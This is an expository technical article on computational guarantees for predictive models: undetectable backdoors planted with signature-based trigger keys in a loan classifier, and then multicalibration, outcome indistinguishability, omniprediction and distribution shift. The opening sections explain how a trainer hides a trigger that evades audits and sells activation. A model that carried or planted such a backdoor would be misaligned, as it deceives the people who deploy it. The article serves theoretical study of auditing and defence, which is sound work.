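# Guarantees against bounded tests and distinguishers, and whether they survive a secret trigger key

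## What is a guarantee against bounded tests, and what is a trigger key?

Many guarantees that computer scientists can prove about a predictive model hold only against opponents with limited computing power. Under such a guarantee, no procedure that finishes in a reasonable time can find an input on which the model fails, or none can distinguish its predictions from real outcomes, though a procedure with unlimited time might. Cryptographers have used these guarantees for decades, and machine learning theorists have adopted them. Backdoors make the value of such guarantees uncertain, because whoever trains a model can build in a hidden behaviour that only specially marked inputs trigger, and can keep the secret key needed to mark them.

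*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, and approves or refuses the loan. When the bank receives the classifier, it runs it on held-back applications and counts the mistakes. This test is easy to run and measures accuracy well, but it is very unlikely to reveal how the classifier treats rare inputs. Suppose Snoogle has made the classifier approve any application that meets some hidden condition, and that an ordinary application meets the condition by accident with probability $2^{-128}$. The chance that a million held-back applications include even one of these is below $10^{-32}$. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells a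 paying customer which of the last bits of the requested amount to change to get approved.

More random spot checks will not help the bank much. It could instead hire somebody to search for such applications on purpose. Whether the search can succeed depends on how much the searcher can compute.

### Efficient procedures and negligible chances

Cryptographers call a procedure efficient if it runs in probabilistic polynomial time, meaning that it may make random choices and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a number $n$, the security parameter. The security parameter is roughly the length of the secret key in bits, and it sets how hard a scheme is to break. Each extra bit adds a little work for someone who has the key but doubles the work for someone who tries every possible key. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, so a machine that tried a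 trillion of them a second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all.

These guarantees require a limit on the adversary. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an adversary with unlimited time could find their backdoor's secret, a list of whole numbers, by exhaustive search. The backdoor would then give its owner no advantage over anyone else.

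A probability is negligible if it is smaller than one over any polynomial in $n$, once $n$ is large enough. So $2^{-n}$ is negligible and $n^{-100}$ is not, even though $n^{-100}$ is far smaller at $n = 128$ and stays smaller until $n$ reaches about a thousand. The definition is useful because an attacker who repeats a negligible-chance attack any polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance overall. But it describes only how the probability shrinks as $n$ grows, so it gives no bound for a particular key length. A figure for a real system requires a concrete limit on the attacker and a concrete probability.

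A guarantee's bounded class is the set of procedures it covers. The limit may be on a procedure's running time, its circuit size (the number of elementary logic gates needed to carry it out) or the length of its description.

With these terms one can define what it means for two things to look the same. Take two sources of data, $P_n$ and $Q_n$, and a distinguisher $A$, which is a procedure that receives a sample from one of them and outputs 0 or 1. Its distinguishing advantage is

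$$\left|\Pr_{z \sim P_n}[A(z)=1]-\Pr_{z \sim Q_n}[A(z)=1]\right|.$$

The sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. Statistical closeness is a stronger property because it bounds the advantage of every distinguisher, no matter how long it runs.

The stronger property still allows secrets to be found. Bogdanov and colleagues plant backdoors in a class of neural networks so that honest and tampered networks are statistically close, even for someone who reads all the weights. The secret gives its owner pairs of very different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. A searcher with unlimited computing power would find such a pair in a tampered network, but would also find one in an honest network, so finding one would not prove tampering. Hiding the secret therefore depends on limits to the searcher's computing power,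 but hiding the fact that someone planted it does not.

### Two forms of guarantee

The bank can ask for a guarantee about searching. Let $M$ be the model, $\mathrm{Bad}(M)$ the set of inputs on which it misbehaves, and $\mathcal{S}$ a bounded class of samplers, that is, procedures that produce inputs. The sampler form is

$$\text{for every } S \in \mathcal{S}:\quad \Pr\big[x \leftarrow S(M):\ x \in \mathrm{Bad}(M)\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

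For the bank, a bad input might be an application that Snoogle's classifier approves but a clean model would refuse. The clean model is the one that honest training would have produced.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define such a guarantee through a game. A challenger trains a classifier on random examples, then gives an attacker the classifier and a new example with its correct label. The attacker may query the classifier and draw further examples before submitting an altered version of the input. The attacker wins if the altered version differs from the original in at most $b$ positions and the classifier gives it a wrong label. If the classifier instead outputs a special symbol meaning that it has detected tampering, the attacker loses. The classifier's risk is the highest chance of winning for any attacker in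 the class. A classifier is computationally robust with risk $R$ if, for every polynomial limit on the attackers' circuit size, this chance is at most $R$ plus a negligible amount. A concrete version of the definition fixes the circuit size and drops the negligible term.

A guarantee against bounded tests does not imply that bad inputs are absent, or even scarce. Garg and colleagues construct a learning problem with two possible labels and a classifier whose risk is almost zero against efficient attackers but about one half, no better than a coin toss, against unlimited ones. They also prove a converse: if the ordinary examples come from an efficient sampler, any appreciable gap between what efficient and unlimited attackers can do implies that some problems in the class NP (those whose solutions are easy to check) are hard to solve on average. A sampler guarantee that holds despite the existence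 of bad inputs therefore always depends on an assumption about computational hardness. Most cryptographers believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved the ones in use.

The distinguisher form concerns resemblance. For a bounded class $\mathcal{A}$ of distinguishers and two sources $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$\text{for every } A \in \mathcal{A}:\quad \left|\Pr_{z \sim P}[A(z)=1]-\Pr_{z \sim Q}[A(z)=1]\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

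What the bank learns depends on the two sources. They could be the honest training procedure and Snoogle's, with $A$ examining the finished model. If the classifier reports a probability of repayment, they could instead be the true repayment records and records whose outcomes are drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses this second comparison to define its property. There, $\varepsilon$ is usually a fixed tolerance such as 0.01, which is far from negligible.

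The two forms differ in how much control the opponent has over the input. A sampler picks the input, and may pick a very strange one, while a distinguisher that compares repayment records must judge whatever applicants the sources deliver. This difference matters a good deal once somebody has planted a trigger, because the purpose of a trigger is to let someone pick an input that would not ordinarily occur.

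### Tests and distinguishers

Writers on the subject often use "test" and "distinguisher" interchangeably, but Dwork and colleagues separate them. A test is something a good predictor should pass, and passing it more often is better. With a distinguisher, the aim is to make it output 1 exactly as often on the imitation as on the real thing, so outputting 1 more often can be a failure.

Their example uses two groups of people, $S$ and $T$. The distinguisher estimates the rate of positive outcomes in each group, outputs 0 with a probability equal to the difference between the two rates, and outputs 1 otherwise. Suppose that at the bank 90% of applicants in $S$ repay and 60% in $T$. On real records, the distinguisher outputs 1 with probability 0.7. If a predictor assigns everybody a 75% chance of repaying, the two rates agree on records drawn from its predictions, and the distinguisher outputs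 1 nearly always. This would be a perfect score on a test of equal treatment, but here it means the distinguisher can tell the predictor's records from real ones with an advantage of about 0.3. If the groups really did repay equally often, the same procedure would detect a predictor that assigned them different rates.

The other difference is whom the predictor competes with. In the forecasting literature, a test is acceptable only if a forecaster who announced the real probabilities would pass it with high probability, whatever those probabilities are. In the setting of Sandroni (2003), *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, a forecaster announces a probability in each period, an outcome follows, and a test either rejects the forecaster or does not, based on the whole sequence of forecasts and outcomes. Sandroni proved that for any acceptable test, a forecaster who knows nothing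 about the process can produce forecasts that the test will not reject on any sequence of outcomes.

The proof uses a minimax theorem, a result about games in which the order of play doesn't matter. Here the game is between the forecaster and the process that generates the outcomes. A forecaster who knew the process could pass the test by announcing the true probabilities, so for every process there is a strategy that passes. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do as well by choosing first, so there is a single randomized strategy that works against every process. The proof shows that this strategy exists, but not how to construct it. Snoogle could in principle use such a strategy to pass the bank's test of its repayment forecasts while knowing nothing about the applicants.

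Later work quantified the result and found its limits. According to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), if an expert may hold any opinion and a test accepts the truth with probability $1-\varepsilon$, an ignorant expert can pass it with probability $1-\varepsilon-\delta$, for any $\delta>0$. Shmaya proved that an ignorant expert can pass any Borel test that compares predictions with what actually happened, a class that includes practically any test one could write down. But if the tester may also examine what the expert would have forecast after histories that never occurred, there are tests that an ignorant expert cannot reliably pass, as *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) recounts. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) gives one such test for experts who must announce a complete theory in advance. It also cautions that, against any finite list of candidate processes, an ignorant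 expert can still avoid rejection almost surely by suitably randomizing the choice of theory.

None of these theorems limits computation. Sandroni's test can be any function, and it can still be beaten because its designer has promised that it will never reject the truth. A report that a predictor has passed many tests may therefore contain little information. A distinguisher is not bound by that promise and compares the predictor with the one reality that produced the records, as in the example of the two groups of applicants. The bank therefore usually learns more by asking for the distinguisher form of the guarantee.

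### Signatures and trigger keys

What Snoogle needs is a condition that it can satisfy at will and that nobody else can. Digital signatures supply one. A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms:

- Key generation, $\mathsf{Gen}(1^n)$, produces a secret signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a public verification key $\mathsf{vk}$.
- Signing, $\mathsf{Sign}(\mathsf{sk}, m)$, produces a signature $\sigma$ on a message $m$.
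- Verification, $\mathsf{Verify}(\mathsf{vk}, m, \sigma)$, accepts or rejects.

The scheme is unforgeable if every efficient adversary $F$ that holds $\mathsf{vk}$, and that can obtain signatures on messages of its own choosing, still fails to make a new one:

$$\Pr\Big[(\mathsf{sk},\mathsf{vk})\leftarrow \mathsf{Gen}(1^n);\ (m^*,\sigma^*)\leftarrow F^{\mathsf{Sign}(\mathsf{sk},\cdot)}(\mathsf{vk}):\ \mathsf{Verify}(\mathsf{vk},m^*,\sigma^*)=\text{accept}\Big]\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

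Here $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a negligible chance. Authors differ slightly over what counts as new. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, require only that the adversary cannot sign a new message. Goldwasser and colleagues use a stronger version, in which a second signature on an already signed message also counts as a forgery. Both versions are achievable if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

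Anyone with the public verification key can therefore quickly recognise a signed message, but making one requires the secret key. Huge numbers of valid message-signature pairs exist, but seeing thousands of them would not help someone without the secret key produce another.

A backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues define it, is a pair of efficient algorithms. The first, $\mathsf{Backdoor}$, stands in for honest training. It receives examples and the security parameter and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a key $\mathsf{bk}$. The second, $\mathsf{Activate}$, receives an ordinary input $x$ and the key, and returns a new input $x'$ such that

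$$\|x-x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x),$$

where the two possible decisions are $+1$ and $-1$ and $\gamma$ limits the size of the change. A refused application goes in, and out comes one that looks almost identical and wins approval. The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers that come out of $\mathsf{Backdoor}$ are computationally indistinguishable from those that come out of honest training. The definition has a black-box version, in which the distinguisher may only feed inputs to the classifier and watch the outputs, and a stricter white-box version, in which it also sees the weights.

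The key $\mathsf{bk}$ is the trigger key. A triggered input is one on which the planted behaviour fires, and the trigger mass is the probability that an input from the ordinary distribution is triggered. In the simplest case, the backdoored model agrees with a clean model on everything except triggered inputs. The trigger mass then has to be tiny, or the bank's routine accuracy check would start to detect the difference. Snoogle is the planter. A key holder is anyone who has the key, including Snoogle, a friend Snoogle gives it to, or a thief who copies it.

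In one of their constructions, the trigger key is a signing key, and the classifier contains the matching verification key. An engineer at the bank who extracted the verification key could recognise every triggered application but could not write one. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a stronger form of secrecy, in which the defender cannot even work out from examples which inputs are triggers. He proves that a planter who acts only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot achieve it, because a training procedure that installs the trigger condition from labelled examples is itself a way to learn that condition. This restriction does not apply to Snoogle, which hands over the finished weights.

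Unforgeability is itself a guarantee in the sampler form. The samplers are the efficient procedures that hold the verification key, the "bad" outputs are new valid signatures, and $\varepsilon$ is negligible. The signer routinely produces such outputs, but this doesn't break the scheme, because it was never meant to stop the signer. The bank, however, wants to know that no one will slip a bad application past its classifier, and Snoogle's customers are exactly the people it wants to stop. Since $\mathsf{Activate}$ is an efficient algorithm, an efficient procedure with the key can easily do what the bank's guarantee rules out for every efficient procedure in its class. How useful is a guarantee against a bounded class when somebody holds such a key, and in what sense, if any, does it cover that person?

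## What do multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability promise?

Suppose the bank asks Snoogle for a model that estimates each applicant's probability of repaying. Nobody can observe this probability, because each applicant takes out the loan once and either repays it or doesn't. The bank can only compare the estimates with records of who repaid. Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are two ways to make that comparison strict, and they are nearly the same condition.

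Each application $x$ has an outcome $y$, which is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. Applications come from the ordinary distribution $D$. A predictor $p$ assigns each application a number $p(x)$ between 0 and 1, and $p^*(x)$ is the true chance that $y=1$ given $x$. The theory allows repayment to be fully determined by the application, in which case $p^*(x)$ is 0 or 1 for every $x$. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which half the people are certain to have outcome 1 and the rest are certain to have outcome 0, but no efficient observer can guess who is in which half. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is then wrong about each person, but it is the best prediction that limited computation allows, and no efficient observer could tell the actual outcomes from fair coin tosses.

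### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A predictor is calibrated if, among the applicants who receive the prediction $v$, a fraction $v$ repay:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v\,]=v \quad\text{for every value } v \text{ that } p \text{ takes.}$$

Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. A bank whose customers repay 80% of the time can predict 0.8 for everyone and be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about individual customers. A calibrated predictor can also be badly wrong about a small group if its errors on other people cancel those out.

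In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed two stronger conditions, as protection for groups that predictions might treat unfairly. Both refer to a chosen collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups. The groups may overlap and there may be a great many of them, but an efficient procedure must be able to decide who belongs to each. Multiaccuracy with tolerance $\alpha$ requires the average prediction to be right in every group:

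$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[p^*(x)\mid x\in S]-\mathbb{E}[p(x)\mid x\in S]\,\big|\le\alpha \quad\text{for every } S\in\mathcal{C}.$$

Multicalibration requires calibration inside every group:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[p^*(x)\mid x\in S,\ p(x)=v]-v\,\big|\le\alpha \quad\text{for every } S\in\mathcal{C} \text{ and every value } v.$$

A small example shows the difference. The bank has 1,000 past applicants, and its collection contains the self-employed, the under-30s and the whole population.

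| Applicants | Number | Repaid | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 and self-employed | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 30 or over and self-employed | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Under 30, not self-employed | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 30 or over, not self-employed | 400 | 320 | 80% |

A predictor that gives everyone a 0.8 probability of repaying is right on average for the whole population (800 of 1,000 repaid) and for the self-employed (320 of 400). Its prediction is too high for the under-30s, of whom 210 of 300, or 70%, repaid.

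The bank can restore multiaccuracy by predicting 0.7 for all under-30s, 0.833 for the older self-employed and 0.85 for the rest. All three averages are now right, but the young self-employed still receive a prediction of 0.7 when only half of them repay. Multicalibration rules this out because those 100 people are exactly the self-employed applicants with the prediction 0.7. The overlap of the two groups was not on the list, but multicalibration covers it here because the overlap has a different prediction from the rest of the self-employed.

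Correcting one slice at a time, the bank could go from the constant 0.8 to a multicalibrated predictor in four steps:

1. Lower the under-30s to 0.7.
2. Lower the self-employed who now have 0.7 to 0.5.
3. Raise the under-30s who still have 0.7 to 0.8, since 160 of those 200 repaid.
4. Raise the self-employed who have 0.8 to 0.9.

The third step partly undoes the first, which is typical when groups overlap. The average squared distance between $p$ and $p^*$ still falls at every step, from 0.012 to 0.009, 0.005, 0.003 and 0.

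The formal definition has to exempt tiny slices, because no finite set of records can establish what happens in them. Dwork and colleagues count a slice only if it contains at least a share $\alpha/m_S$ of its group, where $m_S$ is the number of different predictions made within the group. The exempt slices therefore make up at most a share $\alpha$ of any group. They rejected a more lenient rule, in which the permitted gap grows as the slice gets rarer. Under that rule, a predictor could assign $1/\alpha$ different values at random. Every slice would then have a probability of at most about $\alpha$ and the permitted gap would be about 1, so the predictor would pass even though its predictions gave the bank no information.

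The right definition of approximate calibration is still unsettled. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between each prediction and the true rate among the people who receive it. If one applicant repays, another doesn't, and both get a prediction of 0.5, the error is zero. If the prediction changes to 0.501 for the one who repays and 0.499 for the other, each value applies to only one person, and the error jumps to 0.499. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) list four desirable properties of a measure: it should keep the benefits of perfect calibration, be easy to estimate, change little when the predictions change slightly, and extend beyond yes-or-no outcomes. No known measure has all four. They recommend treating calibration error as the largest advantage that a limited class of distinguishers can achieve, which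 is the approach outcome indistinguishability takes.

### Four levels of access

Outcome indistinguishability is the distinguisher form of guarantee, with real records as one source and simulated records as the other. Let $D(p)$ be the distribution of simulated records, in which $x$ comes from $D$ but the outcome $\tilde y$ is 1 with probability $p(x)$. The condition, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, is that for every $A$ in the class $\mathcal{A}$,

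$$\Big|\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[A(x,y;p)=1]-\Pr_{(x,\tilde y)\sim D(p)}[A(x,\tilde y;p)=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon .$$

The last argument, $p$, stands for whatever the distinguisher may learn about the predictor. Dwork and colleagues define four levels:

- With no access, the distinguisher sees only the application and the outcome.
- With sample access, it also sees the prediction $p(x)$ for that application.
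- With oracle access, it may query the predictor on any other applications it likes, for instance the same application with a different income.
- With code access, it receives the full description of the predictor.

A distinguisher at any level can imitate those at the levels above it in the list, apart from some overhead for running the code.

At all four levels, the application to be classified is drawn from $D$, and the distinguisher never chooses it. A distinguisher with oracle or code access can try strange inputs, but it can use the results only to help decide whether an ordinary application has a real or a simulated outcome. Its advantage is an average over $D$, so an application that nobody would ordinarily submit adds almost nothing to it. A predictor can therefore behave absurdly on such an application and still satisfy the definition, even with code access.

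Oracle access helps only if the queries can depend on the application at hand. If a distinguisher must make all its queries in advance and can keep only $t$ bits of notes, we can replace it with $2^t$ sample-access distinguishers, each with one possible set of notes built in. A predictor that fools all of them also fools the original. A distinguisher that sees $m$ records at once also gains a limited amount. With oracle access and some real records to practise on, it has at most $m$ times the advantage of the best single-record distinguisher of about the same size. The proof replaces real outcomes with simulated ones, one record at a time, so some single replacement must account for at least $1/m$ of the total change.

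### From groups to distinguishers and back

No-access outcome indistinguishability is equivalent to multiaccuracy, and the sample-access level is equivalent to multicalibration. To translate a group $S$ into a distinguisher, let $A_S(x,y)$ output 1 if $x$ belongs to $S$ and $y=1$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\Delta_{A_S}(p)$ be its advantage, and let $\nabla_S(p)$ be the group's violation, the gap between the true and the predicted average in $S$. Then

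$$\nabla_S(p)=\Big|\Pr[y=1\mid x\in S]-\Pr[\tilde y=1\mid x\in S]\Big|=\frac{\big|\Pr[y=1,\,x\in S]-\Pr[\tilde y=1,\,x\in S]\big|}{\Pr[x\in S]}=\frac{\Delta_{A_S}(p)}{\Pr[x\in S]} .$$

In the bank's example, under the constant prediction 0.8, the distinguisher for the under-30s outputs 1 on 21% of real records and on $0.3\times0.8=24\%$ of simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.03. Dividing this by the group's probability of 0.3 gives the violation of 0.1 found earlier.

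The division matters little for a group of that size, but it makes the bound useless for a rare one. If no distinguisher has an advantage above 0.01, the violation among the under-30s is at most about 0.033. For a group that makes up one applicant in ten thousand, the same calculation gives a bound of 100, which guarantees nothing because a violation can never exceed 1. A set of triggered inputs would ordinarily be far rarer than one in ten thousand.

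Conversely, each distinguisher $A$ defines two groups: the applications on which it outputs 1 when shown the outcome 0, and those on which it outputs 1 when shown the outcome 1. The advantage of $A$ is at most the sum of the multiaccuracy violations on these two groups, so multiaccuracy with tolerance $\varepsilon/2$ on both gives no-access indistinguishability with tolerance $\varepsilon$. Deciding whether an application belongs to either group takes about as much computation as running $A$.

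For multicalibration, the distinguisher for a group and a value $v$ also checks that the prediction is $v$, which requires sample access. The loss in tolerance is larger. If the predictor uses $m$ different values and the rarest group has probability $\gamma$, Dwork and colleagues need indistinguishability with tolerance $\alpha^2\gamma/m$ to obtain multicalibration with tolerance $\alpha$. With ten values, a rarest group of 30% and $\alpha=0.1$, the bank has to show that no distinguisher in the class has an advantage above 0.0003. Going from multicalibration to indistinguishability loses only a factor of four in tolerance.

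A predictor $p$ can meet these guarantees without being close to $p^*$. Dwork and colleagues point out that their positive results can also be read as an unwelcome proof that one can learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection of outcomes will expose.

If the bank only wants to make good lending decisions, it may need less than multicalibration. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that, for every loss function in a large family, lets anyone make decisions about as good as those of the best rule in a benchmark class. Multicalibration is enough to guarantee this, but until recently nobody knew whether some weaker form of it was also necessary. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that it is not. An omnipredictor can even get the overall average wrong by 25 percentage points.

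They argue that moving an omnipredictor's values towards $p^*$, by any amount and on any inputs, cannot make it worse for decisions. If exactly half of the applicants repay, in a pattern too complicated for any benchmark rule to capture, then predicting 1/2 for everyone is an omnipredictor. Raising the prediction to 1 for those who will repay, and leaving the others at 1/2, gives another omnipredictor, but its average prediction is 0.75 while the true average is 0.5.

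A stronger condition, loss outcome indistinguishability, uses distinguishers built from the loss functions and the benchmark rules. It requires the predictor's comparison with each rule to look the same on real and simulated outcomes. Casacuberta and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the losses, this condition is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines calibration over the whole population with multiaccuracy in the groups. A bank therefore needs the group guarantees if it wants to check its expected losses by simulation, but it may not need them if it only wants good decisions.

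### Audit and update

Dwork and colleagues construct predictors for all four levels with one algorithm, which alternates between looking for a successful distinguisher and using it to repair the predictor:

1. Start with $p(x)=1/2$ for every $x$.
2. For each $A\in\mathcal{A}$, estimate the signed advantage $\Delta_A$, the frequency of 1s on real records minus the frequency on records simulated from the current $p$.
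3. If every $|\Delta_A|$ is at most $\varepsilon$, stop and return $p$.
4. Otherwise pick an $A$ with $|\Delta_A|>\varepsilon$, let $\delta_A(x)=A(x,1;p)-A(x,0;p)$, replace $p(x)$ by $p(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_A\,\delta_A(x)$, cut the result off at 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

The function $\delta_A$ shows where the distinguisher's output depends on the outcome and in which direction. For the distinguisher $A_S$, it equals 1 inside the group and 0 outside, so the update shifts the predictions for the whole group. The algorithm would lower the constant prediction of 0.8 by only 0.015 for the under-30s, half of the advantage, whereas the hand correction above lowered it by the full 0.1.

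The algorithm stops because the predictor keeps getting closer to the truth. Measure the distance by $\phi(p)=\mathbb{E}[(p^*(x)-p(x))^2]$, which is never more than 1. Writing out the two probabilities in the advantage gives the identity

$$\Delta_A=\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*(x)-p(x))\,\delta_A(x)\big],$$

so a distinguisher succeeds exactly to the extent that its $\delta_A$ is correlated with the predictor's errors. Expanding the square after an update then gives

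$$\phi(p_{\text{old}})-\phi(p_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ \Delta_A\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p_{\text{old}})\,\delta_A\big]-\tfrac14\Delta_A^2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_A^2]\ \ge\ \tfrac34\Delta_A^2\ >\ \tfrac34\varepsilon^2 .$$

Cutting predictions off at 0 and 1 never moves them further from $p^*$, since $p^*$ lies in that range. The algorithm therefore makes at most $4/(3\varepsilon^2)$ updates, or about 13,000 when $\varepsilon=0.01$. It doesn't need to know $p^*$, which appears only in the proof. The argument also covers distinguishers with oracle or code access to the predictor, even though the predictor keeps changing, because each round runs them on the current version.

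The number of rounds is modest, but a single round may take a long time. Checking every distinguisher takes time proportional to the size of the class. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that, for an arbitrary class, searching for a violation is as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding the best-fitting rule in a class when no rule fits perfectly. Agnostic learning is hard for many natural classes.

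The minimum number of records needed for multicalibration with expected calibration error $\varepsilon$ in each group is now known to grow as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, up to logarithmic factors and for collections of groups of moderate size. Until this year, only randomized predictors reached that rate, and they can give two identical applicants different answers. The best deterministic construction needed about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ records. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, that is a trillion records instead of a million.

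*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) closed this gap with a deterministic predictor that reaches the optimal rate. Tossing a randomized predictor's coins once and keeping the results fails when single inputs carry a lot of probability. For example, suppose there are two equally likely inputs, one always with outcome 0 and the other always with outcome 1. A randomized predictor gives the first input 1/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 2/3, and does the reverse for the second. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but any fixed choice between 1/3 and 2/3 for each input leaves an error of at least 1/6. To avoid this problem, the paper's algorithm builds a confidence interval for the true rate of each input, narrow for common inputs and wide for rare ones. It restricts the randomized predictor to values near that interval, then tosses the coins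 once and keeps the results. The same method covers any finite class of sample-access distinguishers with about $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ records.

Practitioners mostly use audit-and-update to repair models that are already trained. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, found in simulations that this is worth doing even for accurate models, because a random forest often had lower overall error than a linear model but larger bias within groups. They also proved that the predictor is multicalibrated when the algorithm halts under the usual stopping rule. They described the predictor the algorithm converges to as the best approximation to the ideal predictor that the accumulated corrections can reach. On a finite set of records, enforcing more calibration can eventually reduce accuracy, so they advise stopping early.

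### What stronger access costs

The algorithm also bounds how large the finished predictor has to be. Suppose every distinguisher is a circuit with at most $s$ gates. With sample access, each round adds two copies of one distinguisher to the predictor's circuit, so after order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds the size is

$$O(s/\varepsilon^2).$$

However complex $p^*$ is, a predictor only somewhat larger than the distinguishers will still fool them.

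With oracle access the circuit grows much faster. If a distinguisher makes up to $q$ queries, the new predictor has to contain a copy of the old one for each query, so every round multiplies the size by about $2q+1$. The result is

$$s\cdot q^{\,O(1/\varepsilon^2)} .$$

This bound also does not depend on $p^*$, but even at the loose tolerance $\varepsilon=0.1$ the exponent is of order 100. For code access with distinguishers of polynomial size, the bound is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$. These proofs show that suitable predictors exist, but nobody could build one using the general construction.

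A cleverer construction cannot avoid the problem entirely, as Dwork and colleagues prove by assuming that counting cliques is hard. A $k$-clique in a network is a set of $k$ points that are all joined to each other, and every known method for counting them takes time that grows like $n^{ck}$ for some constant $c$, where $n$ is the number of points. If no method is much faster, there is an efficiently samplable distribution and a class of distinguishers, each running in roughly $n^3$ steps, such that no predictor much faster than $n^{ck}$ achieves outcome indistinguishability against them with tolerance $\varepsilon=1/(100k)$. The predictor therefore needs more and more time as $k$ grows, even though the distinguishers' running time stays the same.

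In the proof, each input is a network together with a number $j$, and the outcome is one bit derived from the number of $j$-cliques. A fast distinguisher could not check this bit unaided, but with oracle access it can query the predictor about smaller cliques. Every $j$-clique that contains a given point corresponds to a $(j-1)$-clique among that point's neighbours, so adding up the $(j-1)$-cliques over all neighbourhoods counts each $j$-clique exactly $j$ times. In a network of four points, all joined, each point's three neighbours have three links among them. The sum over all four points is 12, and dividing by 3 gives the correct number of triangles, 4. If the predictor is right about $(j-1)$-cliques, the distinguisher can quickly check it on $j$-cliques. By induction, a predictor that fools all the distinguishers must be able to count the largest cliques.

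Indistinguishability only makes the predictor right on most inputs, and the distinguisher might query the others. A method by Goldreich and Rothblum avoids this problem by recovering the answer for any network from answers about random-looking ones.

So in some situations, no small predictor can fool even weak distinguishers that can query it. Dwork and colleagues take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query risk-scoring tools instead of giving them only past predictions. The bank has the same reason to insist on query access to Snoogle's model.

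### New populations

All of these guarantees are averages over one distribution $D$, but the bank may open a branch in another town, where the applicants are different. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) showed that a suitably multicalibrated predictor remains right on average for a range of new populations without retraining.

They assume that the new population differs only in who applies, so identical applications have the same chance of repayment in both populations. The density ratio $w(x)$ is how many times as likely an application is in the new population as in the old one. If under-30s make up 30% of the bank's current applicants and 60% of those at the new branch, and nothing else changes, the ratio is 2 for under-30s and 4/7 for everyone else.

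Kim and colleagues replace groups with weight functions $c(x)$, and require

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,(y-p(x))\,]\,\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal{C}.$$

They call this multicalibration, though they note that it is the weaker condition usually known as multiaccuracy. If the density ratio belongs to $\mathcal{C}$, the result follows in one line, because weighting the old population by $w$ turns it into the new one:

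$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[y]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[p(x)]\,\big|=\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,(y-p(x))\,]\,\big|\le\alpha .$$

Only 75.7% of applicants at the new branch would repay, so the constant prediction of 0.8 would be too high. The multiaccurate predictor from the earlier example would do better, because its average prediction there would be exactly 75.7%. But if the new branch served only the young self-employed, the density ratio would be 10 for them and 0 for everyone else. No combination of the bank's listed groups produces that function, and the same predictor would predict a 70% repayment rate when only half the applicants repay.

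The full theorem also covers density ratios that are only approximately in the class. It compares the predictor with a standard statistical method, propensity scoring, which estimates the density ratio $w_\sigma$ for each new population and reweights the old records by it. For every candidate $w_\sigma$ in the class,

$$\text{error of the predictor}\ \le\ \text{error of the reweighted estimate}+\alpha+\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big|w_\sigma(x)-w(x)\big| .$$

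Propensity scoring requires the bank to estimate a new density ratio for every new population, whereas the bank trains the predictor once and then averages its predictions over the new applications.

Kim and colleagues tried this by training on an American health survey of 20,050 adults and estimating 15-year mortality in another of 19,738, whose participants were generally younger. Mortality was 27.67% in the first survey and 17.57% in the second. The table gives the size of the error in percentage points for the whole target population and some of its subgroups.

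| Population | No adjustment | Propensity scoring, one model | Propensity scoring, model per group | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.10 | 2.37 | n/a | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| White | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 4.14 | 4.00 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.91 | 1.55 |
| Age 18 to 24 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
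| Age 75 and over | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.19 |

The multicalibrated forest did about as well as methods that had access to the target population in advance, as expected from the theorem, but it was not the best everywhere. The correction made the plain forest worse for people aged 75 and over, and for those aged 18 to 24 the error was 1.76 points, which is large relative to a true rate of 2.23%.

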